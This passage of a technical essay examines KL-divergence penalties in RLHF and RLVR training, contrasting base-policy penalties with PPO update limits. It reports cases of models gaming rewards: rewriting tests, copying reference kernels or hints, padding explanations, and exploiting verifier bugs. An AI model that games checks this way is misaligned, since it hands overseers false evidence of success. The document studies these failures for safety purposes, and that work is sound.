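With a KL budget of 13.8 nats, the policy could make the event certain. Even a tenth of a nat could make it about 12,000 times as common, so the event is guaranteed to stay very unlikely only when the budget is small. The guarantee improves slowly for events that are rarer under the base policy, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that probability. With 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could still rise to about 52%.

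*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used budgets in this range. The researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment, for continuations of only 24 tokens. Such budgets rule out very little in the worst case, where the policy uses its whole budget to make the harmful event more likely. Here the trained models apparently used it to change the style instead, and human labelers preferred their continuations to the original model's 86% and 88% of the time.

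Developers who choose β instead of a budget can still work out a limit on the KL divergence. Training starts at the base policy, where the penalty is zero. If the trained policy does at least as well as the base policy on the penalized objective, its divergence is at most its gain in proxy reward divided by β. For a reward between 0 and 1, the limit is 1 nat at β = 1 and 25 nats at β = 0.04. A divergence of 25 nats is more than enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain.

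The optimal policy has a tighter limit if the reward is between 0 and some maximum R. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long reasoning problems, proves that the total variation distance between this policy and the base policy is at most (exp(R/β) − 1)·p, where p is the base policy's probability of earning a nonzero reward. With R = 1 and p equal to one in a million, no event's probability can rise by more than about 0.0002 percentage points at β = 1, or 2.2 percentage points at β = 0.1. At β = 0.04 the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

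*SAGE* treats this result as an obstacle, because a model that rarely solves a problem will learn little from its successes. If the rare rewarded responses are exploits, the same result is a protection. Any penalty strong enough to suppress a rare exploit will also suppress an equally rare good answer with the same reward. The protection also depends on the limit on the reward. If the exploiting response in the earlier example scored 30 instead of 3, the optimal policy would give it almost every time, even at β = 1.

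KL divergence has an advantage over some other measures of distance. Cohen and colleagues point out that a limit on total variation would give poor protection even if the base policy were a perfect copy of a trusted person. A limit of 0.1, for example, would let the policy take a catastrophic action 10% of the time even if the base policy never took it. KL(π‖π₀) would be infinite in that case.

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a stricter alternative to a KL limit. A quantilizer samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, so it multiplies the probability of any event by at most 1/q. At 10 nats from the base distribution, q is about 1/22,000, and the quantilizer could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 2%, compared with 76% under a 10-nat KL limit alone.

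### What the argument assumes

The penalty can guard against a flawed reward only if the base policy is acceptable, because it only keeps the trained policy close to the base policy. An accident at OpenAI shows that natural text is not always acceptable. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training continued to pull the policy toward natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, which was coherent, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

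*When to use quantilization* offers a reason to trust a base distribution that comes from human demonstrations. A teacher may forget to mention a possible failure when specifying the reward, but is less likely to forget one they often commit. But a language model's base policy only imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can be close to an imitation of a person without being close to the person. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain harmful action, while a model of that person takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the model is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the model incurs no penalty, yet its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

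Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that the person will behave normally until some new event happens and then do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, no amount of data can count against this explanation. If describing it takes 100 bits more than describing normal behavior, the imitator must keep assigning it a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that acts this way is then penalized for a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats in total, however long it continues and however much data the imitator learned from. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version requires too much computation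 to run, so they could not test it.

The theorem matters for safety because an agent that gets near-maximal reward may be dangerous. If an agent can get the highest reward only by taking control of how people assign it, a penalty has to keep the agent well below that maximum. The theorem describes an idealized imitator, and real language models may assign such behavior much more or much less probability.

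The exploits also have to be rare under the base policy. Making an event with probability p certain requires ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence, which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event but only 2.3 for one that already happens 10% of the time. The summarization experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* fit this pattern. The base policy sometimes copied from the source, and after training with the penalty, the policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers saw this as evidence that labelers were judging something other than the intended quality, perhaps because checking for copying is quick. Copying did keep the summaries accurate, so it was not a pure exploit, but the penalty did little to prevent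 it.

Jaques and colleagues had a similar experience when they applied *Sequence Tutor* to drug-like molecules. They noticed that a model could earn a high reward by repeating a single letter or writing long chains of carbon atoms, and added specific penalties for both. Even then, the trained model favored simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They attribute this partly to how common carbon already was in the original model's output.

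The protection also depends on keeping the reference fixed and the total KL budget small. If an exploit's probability rises from one in a million to 1% and developers then make the trained policy the new reference, a further budget of 1 nat could raise it to about 36%. The same budget measured from the original base policy allows only 9.5%. The budget covers the whole response, so even 0.01 nats per token adds up over about 1,400 tokens to 13.8 nats, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million exploit certain.

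## How the two uses come to be confused

A KL limit can guard against a flawed reward only if it measures distance from the base policy. Papers, textbooks and software manuals often make it hard to tell which model a KL term refers to, because the two kinds of term share symbols, names and even control rules. Most of the writers cited below understand the difference, and their formulas are usually correct, but readers can confuse the two if they rely on the label rather than the formula.

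### Shared symbols

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers, first on worked examples with up to a fixed number of digits, then with reinforcement learning to extend it to longer numbers. Their penalty is the average of log(π_θ/π_θold), where π_θold is the fixed pretrained model. Most papers would write this model as π_ref, and in PPO π_θold means the sampling policy.

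The paper defines the symbol clearly. It uses an algorithm without probability ratios, so it needs no separate symbol for the sampling policy. But a reader who knows PPO and skims the paper could take its title as advice to ignore update limits.

The results show that the penalty pulls the model toward the pretrained model, not the sampling policy. The pretrained model tended to make mistakes at a few decisive steps in each addition. With the standard penalty, the probability of a correct choice at these steps often rose during training and then fell back to where it had started, which Vassoyan and colleagues attribute to the penalty. A penalty toward the sampling policy could not cause this reversal, because it pulls the model only toward its state one batch earlier. When the researchers weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, the trained model kept its gains and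 did significantly better on eight-digit additions.

The letter β also has different meanings in different sources, so a reported value such as β = 0.1 is hard to interpret without the formula. In the PPO paper, β multiplies the divergence from the sampling policy, while in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* it multiplies the divergence from the base policy. Vassoyan and colleagues call their penalty coefficient α and use β for an exponent that controls how much the penalty depends on the pretrained model's certainty. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for GRPO in its TRL training library, mentions a method called IcePop in which β is a bound on the probability ratio between the training and inference engines.

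### Two controllers that look alike

PPO's adaptive KL penalty has a counterpart for the base policy. Schulman and colleagues adjusted their coefficient automatically because no single value worked well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. With λ for the coefficient that limits updates, the two rules are:

```
PPO (2017), after each policy update
    d  =  average of KL(π_old ‖ π)
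    if d < target / 1.5:    λ ← λ / 2
    if d > target · 1.5:    λ ← λ · 2

Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (2019)
    e  =  ( KL(π ‖ π₀) − target ) / target,   clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2
    β  ←  β · (1 + 0.1 · e)
```

The divergence measured in PPO resets to zero with every batch, so its controller can make large corrections and an unsuitable coefficient doesn't last long. The 2019 controller measures divergence accumulated since the start of training, and it adjusts β in much smaller steps. With a target of 10 nats, a reading of 11 raises β by 1%, and any reading of 12 or more raises it by 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments.

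An on-target divergence means something different for each controller. For PPO's controller, it means the latest update was about the right size. For the 2019 controller, it means the policy's total drift is close to its budget, which doesn't show how large the latest update was.

The OpenAI researchers introduced their controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base policy, which made them "hard to compare". This reason had little to do with stability or safety. The same runs used PPO to make the updates, so a single program contained both a limit on each update and a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

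Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on regularization, traces the idea behind the second controller to the first. Software libraries copied the second one. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* specifies that its input is the KL value between the newest policy and the initial policy. OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* describes the same rule as a controller "for PPO training" that helps to "maintain stable training" and also keeps the policy near the reference. The rule could provide both benefits, but a reader could easily mistake it for PPO's own controller.

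### What surveys and textbooks call the penalty

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, discusses the base-policy penalty under the heading "Improving Training Stability", but gives reward overoptimization as the reason for it. The survey describes PPO's clipping in the preceding section and says that it adds stability.

Chaudhari and colleagues have some justification for their heading. They argue that errors in the reward model make the learned value function inaccurate, which makes the gradient updates inaccurate. (PPO uses the value function's predictions of future reward to compute advantages.) But a model can also exploit a reward steadily, while the value function accurately predicts the reward it will earn and the training curves show no sign of trouble. A reader who expects the KL penalty to fix only unstable runs would see no need for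 it in that case.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that "The KL term is the trust region of RLHF." It then discusses the base policy and says that without the term, training can exploit the reward model and make the results worse by human standards. The next section introduces PPO's clipped ratio, which has the sampling policy in the denominator. The content is correct, but "trust region" is also the standard name for the clipped ratio, which the textbook treats separately from the KL term.

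The wording of *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) is confusing in the opposite direction. The paper defines a trust region by the KL divergence from "a fixed reference policy" and then gives the sampling policy as the typical choice. Presumably "fixed" means fixed while the optimizer works through one batch, since the sampling policy changes over a whole run.

Hugging Face's manual also calls the sampling policy a reference. It states that clipping keeps updates from deviating too far "from the reference policy", but the ratio in the accompanying formula has the sampling policy, π_old, in the denominator. The KL penalty in the same formula uses a different model, π_ref. A reader who doesn't check the subscripts would conclude that clipping keeps the model near its starting point.

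### What the software settings refer to

Developers usually see these terms as names in a configuration file. verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, lists the settings `kl_coef`, `kl_loss_coef` and `target_kl`, all of which concern the reference model. The name `target_kl` is easy to misread because PPO's controller also has a target KL. verl's Chinese guide to the settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists another coefficient, `ppo_kl_coef`, without specifying which model it refers to. It appears with the policy-loss options, apart from the reference-model settings, which suggests it concerns the sampling policy.

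OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* groups `init_coef`, `target` and `horizon` under the heading `kl`. These options match the arguments of PyTorch's controller, so the target is almost certainly a limit on total drift. An example command in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* sets up a reference model and turns on the KL loss. The manual for Swift, another training framework, describes its `kl_coef` only as the coefficient for "the KL divergence term".

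| Framework and setting | Model it refers to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TRL: `beta` | Base policy | 0 by default |
| TRL: `epsilon` | Sampling policy | 0.2 by default |
| verl: `kl_loss_coef` | Base policy | 0.001 by default, but the KL loss is off |
| verl: `kl_coef` | Base policy | 0.001 or 0.005 by default, but the KL penalty in the reward is off |
| verl: `target_kl` | Base policy | 0.1 by default, for the adaptive controller only |
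| verl: `clip_ratio` | Sampling policy | 0.2 by default |
| verl: `ppo_kl_coef` | Not stated; probably the sampling policy | 0.1 by default |
| OpenRLHF: `init_coef` | Base policy | 0.00001 in the example command |
| Swift: `kl_coef` | Not stated | 0.05 by default |

The term "base policy" is accurate here only if the developer leaves the reference model fixed. TRL has an option, off by default, that updates the reference model during training.

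The same verl page gives two values for `kl_coef`, 0.005 in the sample configuration and 0.001 in the text below it. The Chinese guide also gives 0.001. The difference has no effect until a developer turns the penalty on, and then it changes the penalty's strength by a factor of five.

A coefficient in a configuration file doesn't show that the penalty is active. verl applies the penalty only if at least one of two switches is on, and both are off by default. With both off, it doesn't enable the reference model either. An active penalty can also be weak. With the coefficient in OpenRLHF's example, 100 nats of divergence would reduce the reward by about 0.001 points.

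TRL sets `beta` to zero by default, so it doesn't load the reference model, which saves memory and time. It also makes only one update per batch by default, and clipping has no effect on the first update. A default run therefore has neither a penalty for moving away from the base policy nor an active clipping limit. The learning rate and a cap on gradient size still restrain each step, but neither measures distance from any model. Yet the manual introduces GRPO as a method that raises the advantage "while ensuring that the model remains close to the reference policy". This describes the original algorithm, and the manual explains further down that TRL leaves out the KL term by default.

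TRL also stops recording the divergence from the reference model when `beta` is zero, so developers who drop the penalty lose their measurement of total drift unless they add their own. The divergence can be logged without the penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that did this with β = 0.

### Do update limits make models safer for free?

Confusion over names is fairly easy to clear up, but a more substantial argument holds that update limits may have a safety benefit that nobody designed them for. It starts from the familiar worry that a powerful optimizer may satisfy a literal goal in a way the person who set it never imagined. For example, someone asks a machine to get a relative out of a burning building, and the machine blows the building up because that moves the relative outside very quickly.

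Modern algorithms seem less likely to produce such solutions. They reinforce actions that did better than a baseline, and TRPO and its successors also limit each update, so a model should move gradually from worse versions of its usual behavior to better ones. It is likely to choose an explosion only if similar actions have already earned high rewards. On this view, researchers who wanted stable training have also made models less prone to bizarre solutions. This only lowers the risk, however, and the algorithms limit changes in actions rather than changes in outcomes, which are what matter.

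These algorithms can't directly reinforce a plan that the model has never tried, because they learn from responses it has actually produced. The update limit isn't the reason, since the same was true of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm without one. The limit makes behavior unsurprising only relative to the sampling policy. If recent batches have rewarded an exploit, the exploit is no longer surprising relative to that policy, and the limit does nothing to discourage it.

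Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, with an implicit KL penalty. As Lambert notes, DPO's derivation starts from the optimal policy under a penalty for diverging from the base policy, so its reference is that fixed model. Someone could mistake this penalty for another limit on how far each update moves the policy.

A common objection to relying on a KL penalty toward the base policy for safety is that it constrains sentences more than plans. The penalty discourages gibberish, but a model can still write fluent, natural paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

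A KL penalty is far larger for strange wording than for one bad decision in ordinary prose. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by rewriting them, and the base policy does this 1% of the time. A policy that always rewrites the tests, but otherwise writes what the base policy would write in those cases, has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the base policy. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.18 points, much less than a reward of 1 for passing. Now suppose a policy always writes the same 24 tokens of gibberish, each with a base probability of 0.001. Its divergence is about 166 nats, and the penalty is 6.6 points.

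A plan that the base policy almost never chooses would cost more, so the penalty isn't blind to plans.

### Why the loose wording is often harmless

Calling the base-policy penalty a trust region is mathematically defensible, although its center stays at the base policy while TRPO's moves after every batch. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that, for a suitable coefficient, the penalized objective is the Lagrangian form of a trust-region problem with a fixed center. A penalty with the right β therefore leads to the same best policy as a hard limit on the divergence. In the earlier example with three responses, the best policy at β = 0.5 was 1.20 nats from the base policy, and a hard limit of 1.20 nats would select the same policy.

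For the first batch, the two penalties are centered on the same model, because training starts from the base policy. Their centers differ once the program replaces the sampling policy.

One term can also serve both purposes if it is strict enough. Suppose the sampling policy and the updated policy are both within K nats of the base policy. By Pinsker's inequality, each is within √(K/2) of the base policy in total variation, so they are within 2√(K/2) of each other. With K = 0.01, that bound is about 0.14, so the limit on distance from the base policy is also a reasonable limit on the size of an update.

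With larger budgets, the second benefit disappears. If a base policy gives two answers equally often, a policy that always gives the first is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats away from it, and so is a policy that always gives the second. A single update could switch the model from one of these policies to the other without changing its distance from the base policy, although the two have no answers in common. The budgets of 6 and 10 nats in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* were much larger than 0.69 nats.

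A penalty can help in practice even without a theoretical guarantee. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. This is evidence that the penalty stabilized training, but it doesn't show whether the penalty kept the agents from exploiting their reward.

### The error that matters

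Loose wording does little harm when the formula is nearby and the reader only wants to know what the algorithm computes. It does more harm when the reader assumes that a run with one protection also has the other. For example, someone might see `epsilon = 0.2` and conclude that the run can't drift far enough to exploit its reward. But the DPPO run with a learned reward model had a stricter kind of update limit and still showed signs of reward hacking.

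The opposite inference fails too, especially when the penalty is part of the reward. In the version Rane and colleagues describe, the penalty compares the sampling policy with the base policy, and both sets of probabilities are fixed once the batch exists. If the optimizer then makes 16 updates on that batch, the penalty is the same at the last update as at the first, however far the policy has moved. It influences which responses the updates favor, but it can't show when an update has gone too far. A penalty in the loss does change with the current policy, but it still measures distance from the base policy.

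Several authors explicitly distinguish the two uses. Rane and colleagues state that the reference policy and the sampling policy "serve different purposes". He and colleagues rewrite clipping as a KL penalty toward the current policy, with coefficient λ, and present it alongside the usual penalty toward the reference policy, with coefficient β. The two terms then look very similar, but each has its own reference model and coefficient, so it is clear what a developer gives up by setting either coefficient to zero.

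Lambert makes the same distinction for agents that take many turns, although one heading in the lecture groups the two as "trust region / KL pen." In TMax, instability grew after about 10 turns and was absent below 5. Lambert attributes the main failure in such long runs to drift from the sampling policy, "not drift from init", meaning the initial model. The final TMax recipe sets β to zero.

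## The case for treating the base-policy penalty as a stability setting

Setting β to zero, as TMax does, makes sense if the base-policy penalty is only a training aid. Many developers of reasoning models and agents treat it as one, keeping the penalty if it helps the model learn and dropping it if it hinders learning.

### One regularizer among several

A regularizer is any addition to training that restrains the optimizer. Lambert lists several besides the KL penalty. For InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, OpenAI mixed ordinary next-token prediction into training to reverse drops in its scores on public language benchmarks. Other researchers added a term to DPO that keeps the preferred response probable in absolute terms, not just more probable than the rejected one. Lambert says developers add most of these regularizers to stabilize one setup and remove them in the next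 generation of models.

The base-policy penalty has had a similar history. The 2019 controller kept adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed value, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training library. Many recipes for reasoning models now have no KL term.

DAPO, an open training system from 2025, left out the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from 2025, used plain PPO with no KL term in the reward or the loss, and its training remained stable.

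A KL penalty in the reward is also harder to set for long responses, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.04, a 10,000-token solution loses 4 points, while a correct answer earns only 1. A β that suits short chat responses can therefore make the penalty larger than the reward for a long solution.

Lambert reports that developers of agents also trained without the KL penalty in 2026. According to the report on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

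### Which drift makes training fail

These developers still restrain their models, but mostly by limiting each update, because the drift that Lambert blames for failed agent runs is from the sampling policy.

An agent working in a computer terminal alternates between writing commands and reading the results, and one attempt can take more than 20 turns. Many systems update the model without waiting for slow attempts to finish, so the policy trained on an attempt may be several versions newer than the one that started it. Some systems also pause an attempt and resume it with a newer version, so one attempt can mix the output of several sampling policies. The mismatch between the inference and training engines adds to the difference between the sampling policies and the policy being trained.

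A base-policy penalty doesn't measure this gap. In the earlier flattery example, suppose the sampling policy had flattered 10% of the time instead of 48%. The data would be badly out of date, and KL(π_old‖π) would rise from 0.0008 to 0.37 nats, but the divergence from the base policy would not change.

The training methods for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 therefore discard the gradient of any token whose probabilities under the two policies differ too much. Lambert compares both methods to DPPO.

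This is a good reason not to rely on the base-policy penalty for stability. It doesn't show that total drift is harmless, since a policy can still exploit its reward when training is stable.

### Training with and without the penalty

Four papers compare runs with and without the penalty. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) and *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a model that answers questions about images. The table also includes TMax.

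| Source | Starting model | β compared with 0 | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B, already trained to reason | 0.001 and 0.01 | Slower learning, with reward leveling off at 0.001; no gain in stability |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained only | 0.001 | Average accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 54.0% without it |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, instruction-tuned | Not stated | 60.5% on MathVista, compared with 64.1% without it; better results on general benchmarks |
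| Tang and colleagues | 104-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, pretrained only | 0.0001 in the main recipe | Steady improvement; without it, entropy and reward collapsed |
| Lambert, on TMax | Not stated | "Small" | Less severe collapse, but lower reward |

The penalty was necessary for training in some runs, while in others it only slowed learning. The runs differed in several ways, so no single cause can explain the disagreement, but some differences probably matter more than others.

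One factor is how tightly the rest of the algorithm limited each update. Tang and colleagues wanted to make rare reasoning tokens much more common, so they used a method that never switches off a token's gradient. It caps the token's probability ratio at 5 when weighting the gradient and sets no lower limit. They also began with batches of 512 split into portions of 32, which allows 16 updates per batch. In a comparison of GRPO with two algorithms that amplify rare tokens more strongly, the faster an algorithm learned, the less stable it was.

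Baronio and colleagues made only two updates per batch and clipped ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.28. Han and colleagues' settings imply that their run also made two updates per batch, with ordinary clipping. Because these settings already restrained the updates, a KL penalty had less instability to prevent.

Without the penalty, training in *Ring-Zero* also seems to have failed because the limits on updates didn't hold. The inference and training engines assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens, then entropy fell and the reward crashed. A separate experiment changed only how the ratio between the two engines' probabilities was calculated. With the original calculation, training collapsed within about 800 steps. Adding IcePop, the method that GLM-5 uses, postponed the collapse to about step 2,700, and a corrected ratio prevented it. Tang and colleagues present the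 corrected ratio and the KL penalty as complementary, so the experiments don't show that either would be enough alone.

The penalty could also do little to limit total drift. At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by about 0.01 points, and because the reference was reset every 400 steps, the penalty stopped counting earlier drift. It is hard to see this penalty as protection against a flawed reward, but it seems to have kept training stable.

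The starting model matters too. Tang and colleagues began with a pretrained model that rarely wrote out its reasoning, and they considered the penalty essential in the first stage of reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned the original model on the shortest correct solutions from that stage and started a second stage without the penalty, judging that it would now restrict exploration unnecessarily. The trillion-parameter version scored 88.1% on the 2026 AIME after fine-tuning and 92.5% after the second stage. But they also changed how the loss weighted long responses, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

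Training can become unstable even when it starts from a model that can already reason. Baronio and colleagues trained such a model, and after about 60 steps it started to write repetitive nonsense. An early sign was that the model, which had always begun its reasoning with "Okay," started to use variants such as "Okay Amigos". The KL penalty did not help, but a strict cap on gradient size and a change in how the loss handled response length delayed the nonsense until step 100. The penalty therefore does not prevent instability in every case, even when the model is visibly departing from its original behavior.

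Short runs can also be misleading. Hong and colleagues found that their model learned faster without the penalty, but its performance on MathVista later declined, while the model with the penalty kept improving slowly. A shorter run would have shown only the benefit of removing the penalty. The main *Kevin* run lasted 40 steps, far fewer than the 800 that the uncorrected *Ring-Zero* run took to collapse.

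Finally, whether the penalty seems worthwhile depends on which abilities researchers test. Hong and colleagues attribute the later decline to forgetting, and their model did worse on general image benchmarks when trained without the penalty. Han and colleagues trained their model without the penalty and tested it only on mathematics, so they might have missed a loss of other abilities.

In Han and colleagues' results, the effect of removing the penalty may also depend on the reward. In one version, they added a bonus for answers to which the model assigned a much higher probability when given the question than without it. Removing the penalty from this version shortened the average answer from 602 to 560 tokens and lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. With a correctness reward alone, accuracy had risen slightly when they removed the penalty. They suggest that without the penalty, the model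 moved further toward whichever part of the reward was dominant. If so, whether removing the penalty helps depends on whether the dominant part measures what the developers want.

### Are verifiable rewards safe to optimize?

Practitioners can answer the safety argument for tasks with verifiable rewards. Lambert states that these rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models", so there is less overoptimization for the penalty to prevent.

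Part of this claim follows from the mathematics. A learned reward model may score an exploit far above any honest response, as in the earlier example with three responses, but a program that returns only 0 or 1 can't. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the rule that equally rewarded responses keep their relative odds under the optimal policy. In theory, training therefore makes accepted responses more common without changing their relative proportions.

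Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the program accepts 2% of the time. The remaining 78% of its answers fail. For a harder question, suppose it answers correctly only 0.1% of the time but finds an accepted wrong answer 1% of the time. The optimal policies are:

| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question, base policy | 20% | 2% | 78% |
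| Easier question, β = 1 | 39.5% | 3.9% | 56.6% |
| Easier question, β = 0.1 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| Harder question, base policy | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Harder question, β = 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% |

On the easier question, one in 11 accepted answers is wrong at every value of β, because weakening the penalty makes exploits and correct answers more common by the same factor. On the harder question, weakening the penalty produces a model that nearly always exploits the checker. A stronger penalty would prevent this only by keeping both exploits and correct answers rare. The argument for dropping the penalty is therefore much better when the model can already solve the task without exploiting the checker.

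In *Kevin*, for example, the reward was 0.3 for a correct kernel plus the speedup over a reference program. In early experiments with a smaller, weaker model, the model often copied the reference program or wrote a broken kernel with a fallback to the reference. Baronio and colleagues explain that when genuine attempts fail, the exploit may be the only response that earns a reward. If one of 16 responses earns a reward and the others get zero, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9, whatever the size of the reward.

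Switching to the stronger QwQ-32B reduced this problem but did not end it. On tasks that required combining several operations, the model rewrote the simple operations and left the ones that needed the most computation to the standard library. The researchers responded with stricter rules, such as giving zero to any response that called the library's functions. They also fixed an error in the benchmark that could let a kernel pass after computing only part of its output, because the rest of the correct result was still in memory. Such a kernel could run faster than one that computed everything, and because the reward had no ceiling, it could also score higher, even though a program did the checking.

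### How verifier errors grow in training

Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies such exploits or only keeps those the base policy already had. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li and colleagues) cites studies on both sides. In one, random verifier errors of up to 20% changed performance by no more than a point. In another, reinforcement learning amplified exploits after the model had seen only a trace of them in earlier training.

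Their own experiment may explain the disagreement. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. In some runs each problem had a different wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared one. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share fell to 2.5% when the wrong answers were different, but was 16% when they were the same.

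The explanation is that all the problems share one set of parameters. If only one problem accepts a wrong answer, training on the other 63 lowers that answer's probability, but if they all accept it, training on each of them raises it. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave each problem separate parameters. By this account, the worst exploits are general tricks that work on many tasks, such as copying a reference solution.

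The results for the shared answer varied greatly among the ten runs, so their average was uncertain. Tripling the learning rate barely changed the reward from the checker, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by about 60 percentage points instead of 3. A developer choosing a learning rate by reward and stability could have picked either value. A tiny model of multiplication can't show how large this effect is in practice, but it shows that an ordinary training setting can change how much a model exploits its reward without changing the reward much.

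*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports much stronger amplification in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The task was to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full marks. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

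If the fine-tuned model had reproduced that mixture on every prompt, filtering alone would have left about half the responses correct. Instead, copying almost completely replaced solving. This fits the explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*, since copying the hint works on every prompt. The setting was also unusually favorable to this exploit, because the researchers had taught the model to copy and put a hint in every prompt.

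Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a fix using only the information that training produces. Suppose the verifier accepts two different answers, A and B. In one case, A is correct and B is an exploit; in the other, the reverse is true. The prompts, responses, rewards and base policy are identical, so any method that uses only these will make the same update in both cases. An update that makes the exploit less likely in one case makes the correct answer less likely in the other. A KL penalty has the same limit. It may still help when exploits are rarer than correct answers under the base policy, but the training data can't show whether they are.

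Outside information can break the tie. When the researchers checked every accepted response and used the results to correct the updates, 97.2% of the model's test responses were correct. When they checked a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% were correct.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested checker errors that a model could discover for itself. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program would allow or block a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool, and a second program could work out exactly which features determined the decision. The researchers trained the model against seven imperfect checkers and used the second program to score the same responses.

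One checker rewarded explanations whose listed features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one response, the model cited eight features when three would have been enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact program raised the true score to 0.871.

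Not every flawed checker caused this. One that scored only the allow-or-block decision soon gave every response full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. A language-model judge did no measurable harm. In ten further runs with the checker that rewarded padding, the true score was always lower than with the exact program, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference varied, so the original figures don't reliably predict how much damage to expect elsewhere.

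Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of failure by testing each checker before training. They gave it pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The checker that encouraged padding did so 21% of the time. This test is harder to run on ordinary software tasks, where an exact answer is rarely available. They cite Rajan's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, which found that the tests for 28.5% of the tasks accepted an incorrect solution.

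Rewards labeled "verifiable" don't always come from a simple program. As the problems in *Ring-Zero* became harder, Tang and colleagues replaced rule-based answer matching with a language model that compared each response with a reference answer. This judge can recognize correct answers in unexpected forms, but it is a learned model and makes errors. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lambert's: a verifiable reward is hard to exploit when the program checks what the developers want and the model can often succeed by doing the task as intended.

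### What the ablations did not measure

None of the comparisons with and without the KL penalty tested its effect on reward hacking. Baronio and colleagues came closest, since they saw both reward hacking and instability, but they tried the penalty only against instability. Han and colleagues measured accuracy and response length. Tang and colleagues tracked reward, entropy and the gap between engines, and Lambert's account of TMax covers reward and collapse. The general benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used can reveal forgetting but not reward hacking.

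This matters most when developers redesign the penalty to help learning. Hong and colleagues got their best results by weakening it for correct answers to difficult questions. If d is the fraction of sampled responses that failed, they multiply β for the successful ones by

```
f(d) = 1 − exp( e · (d − 1) )          where e ≈ 2.718
```

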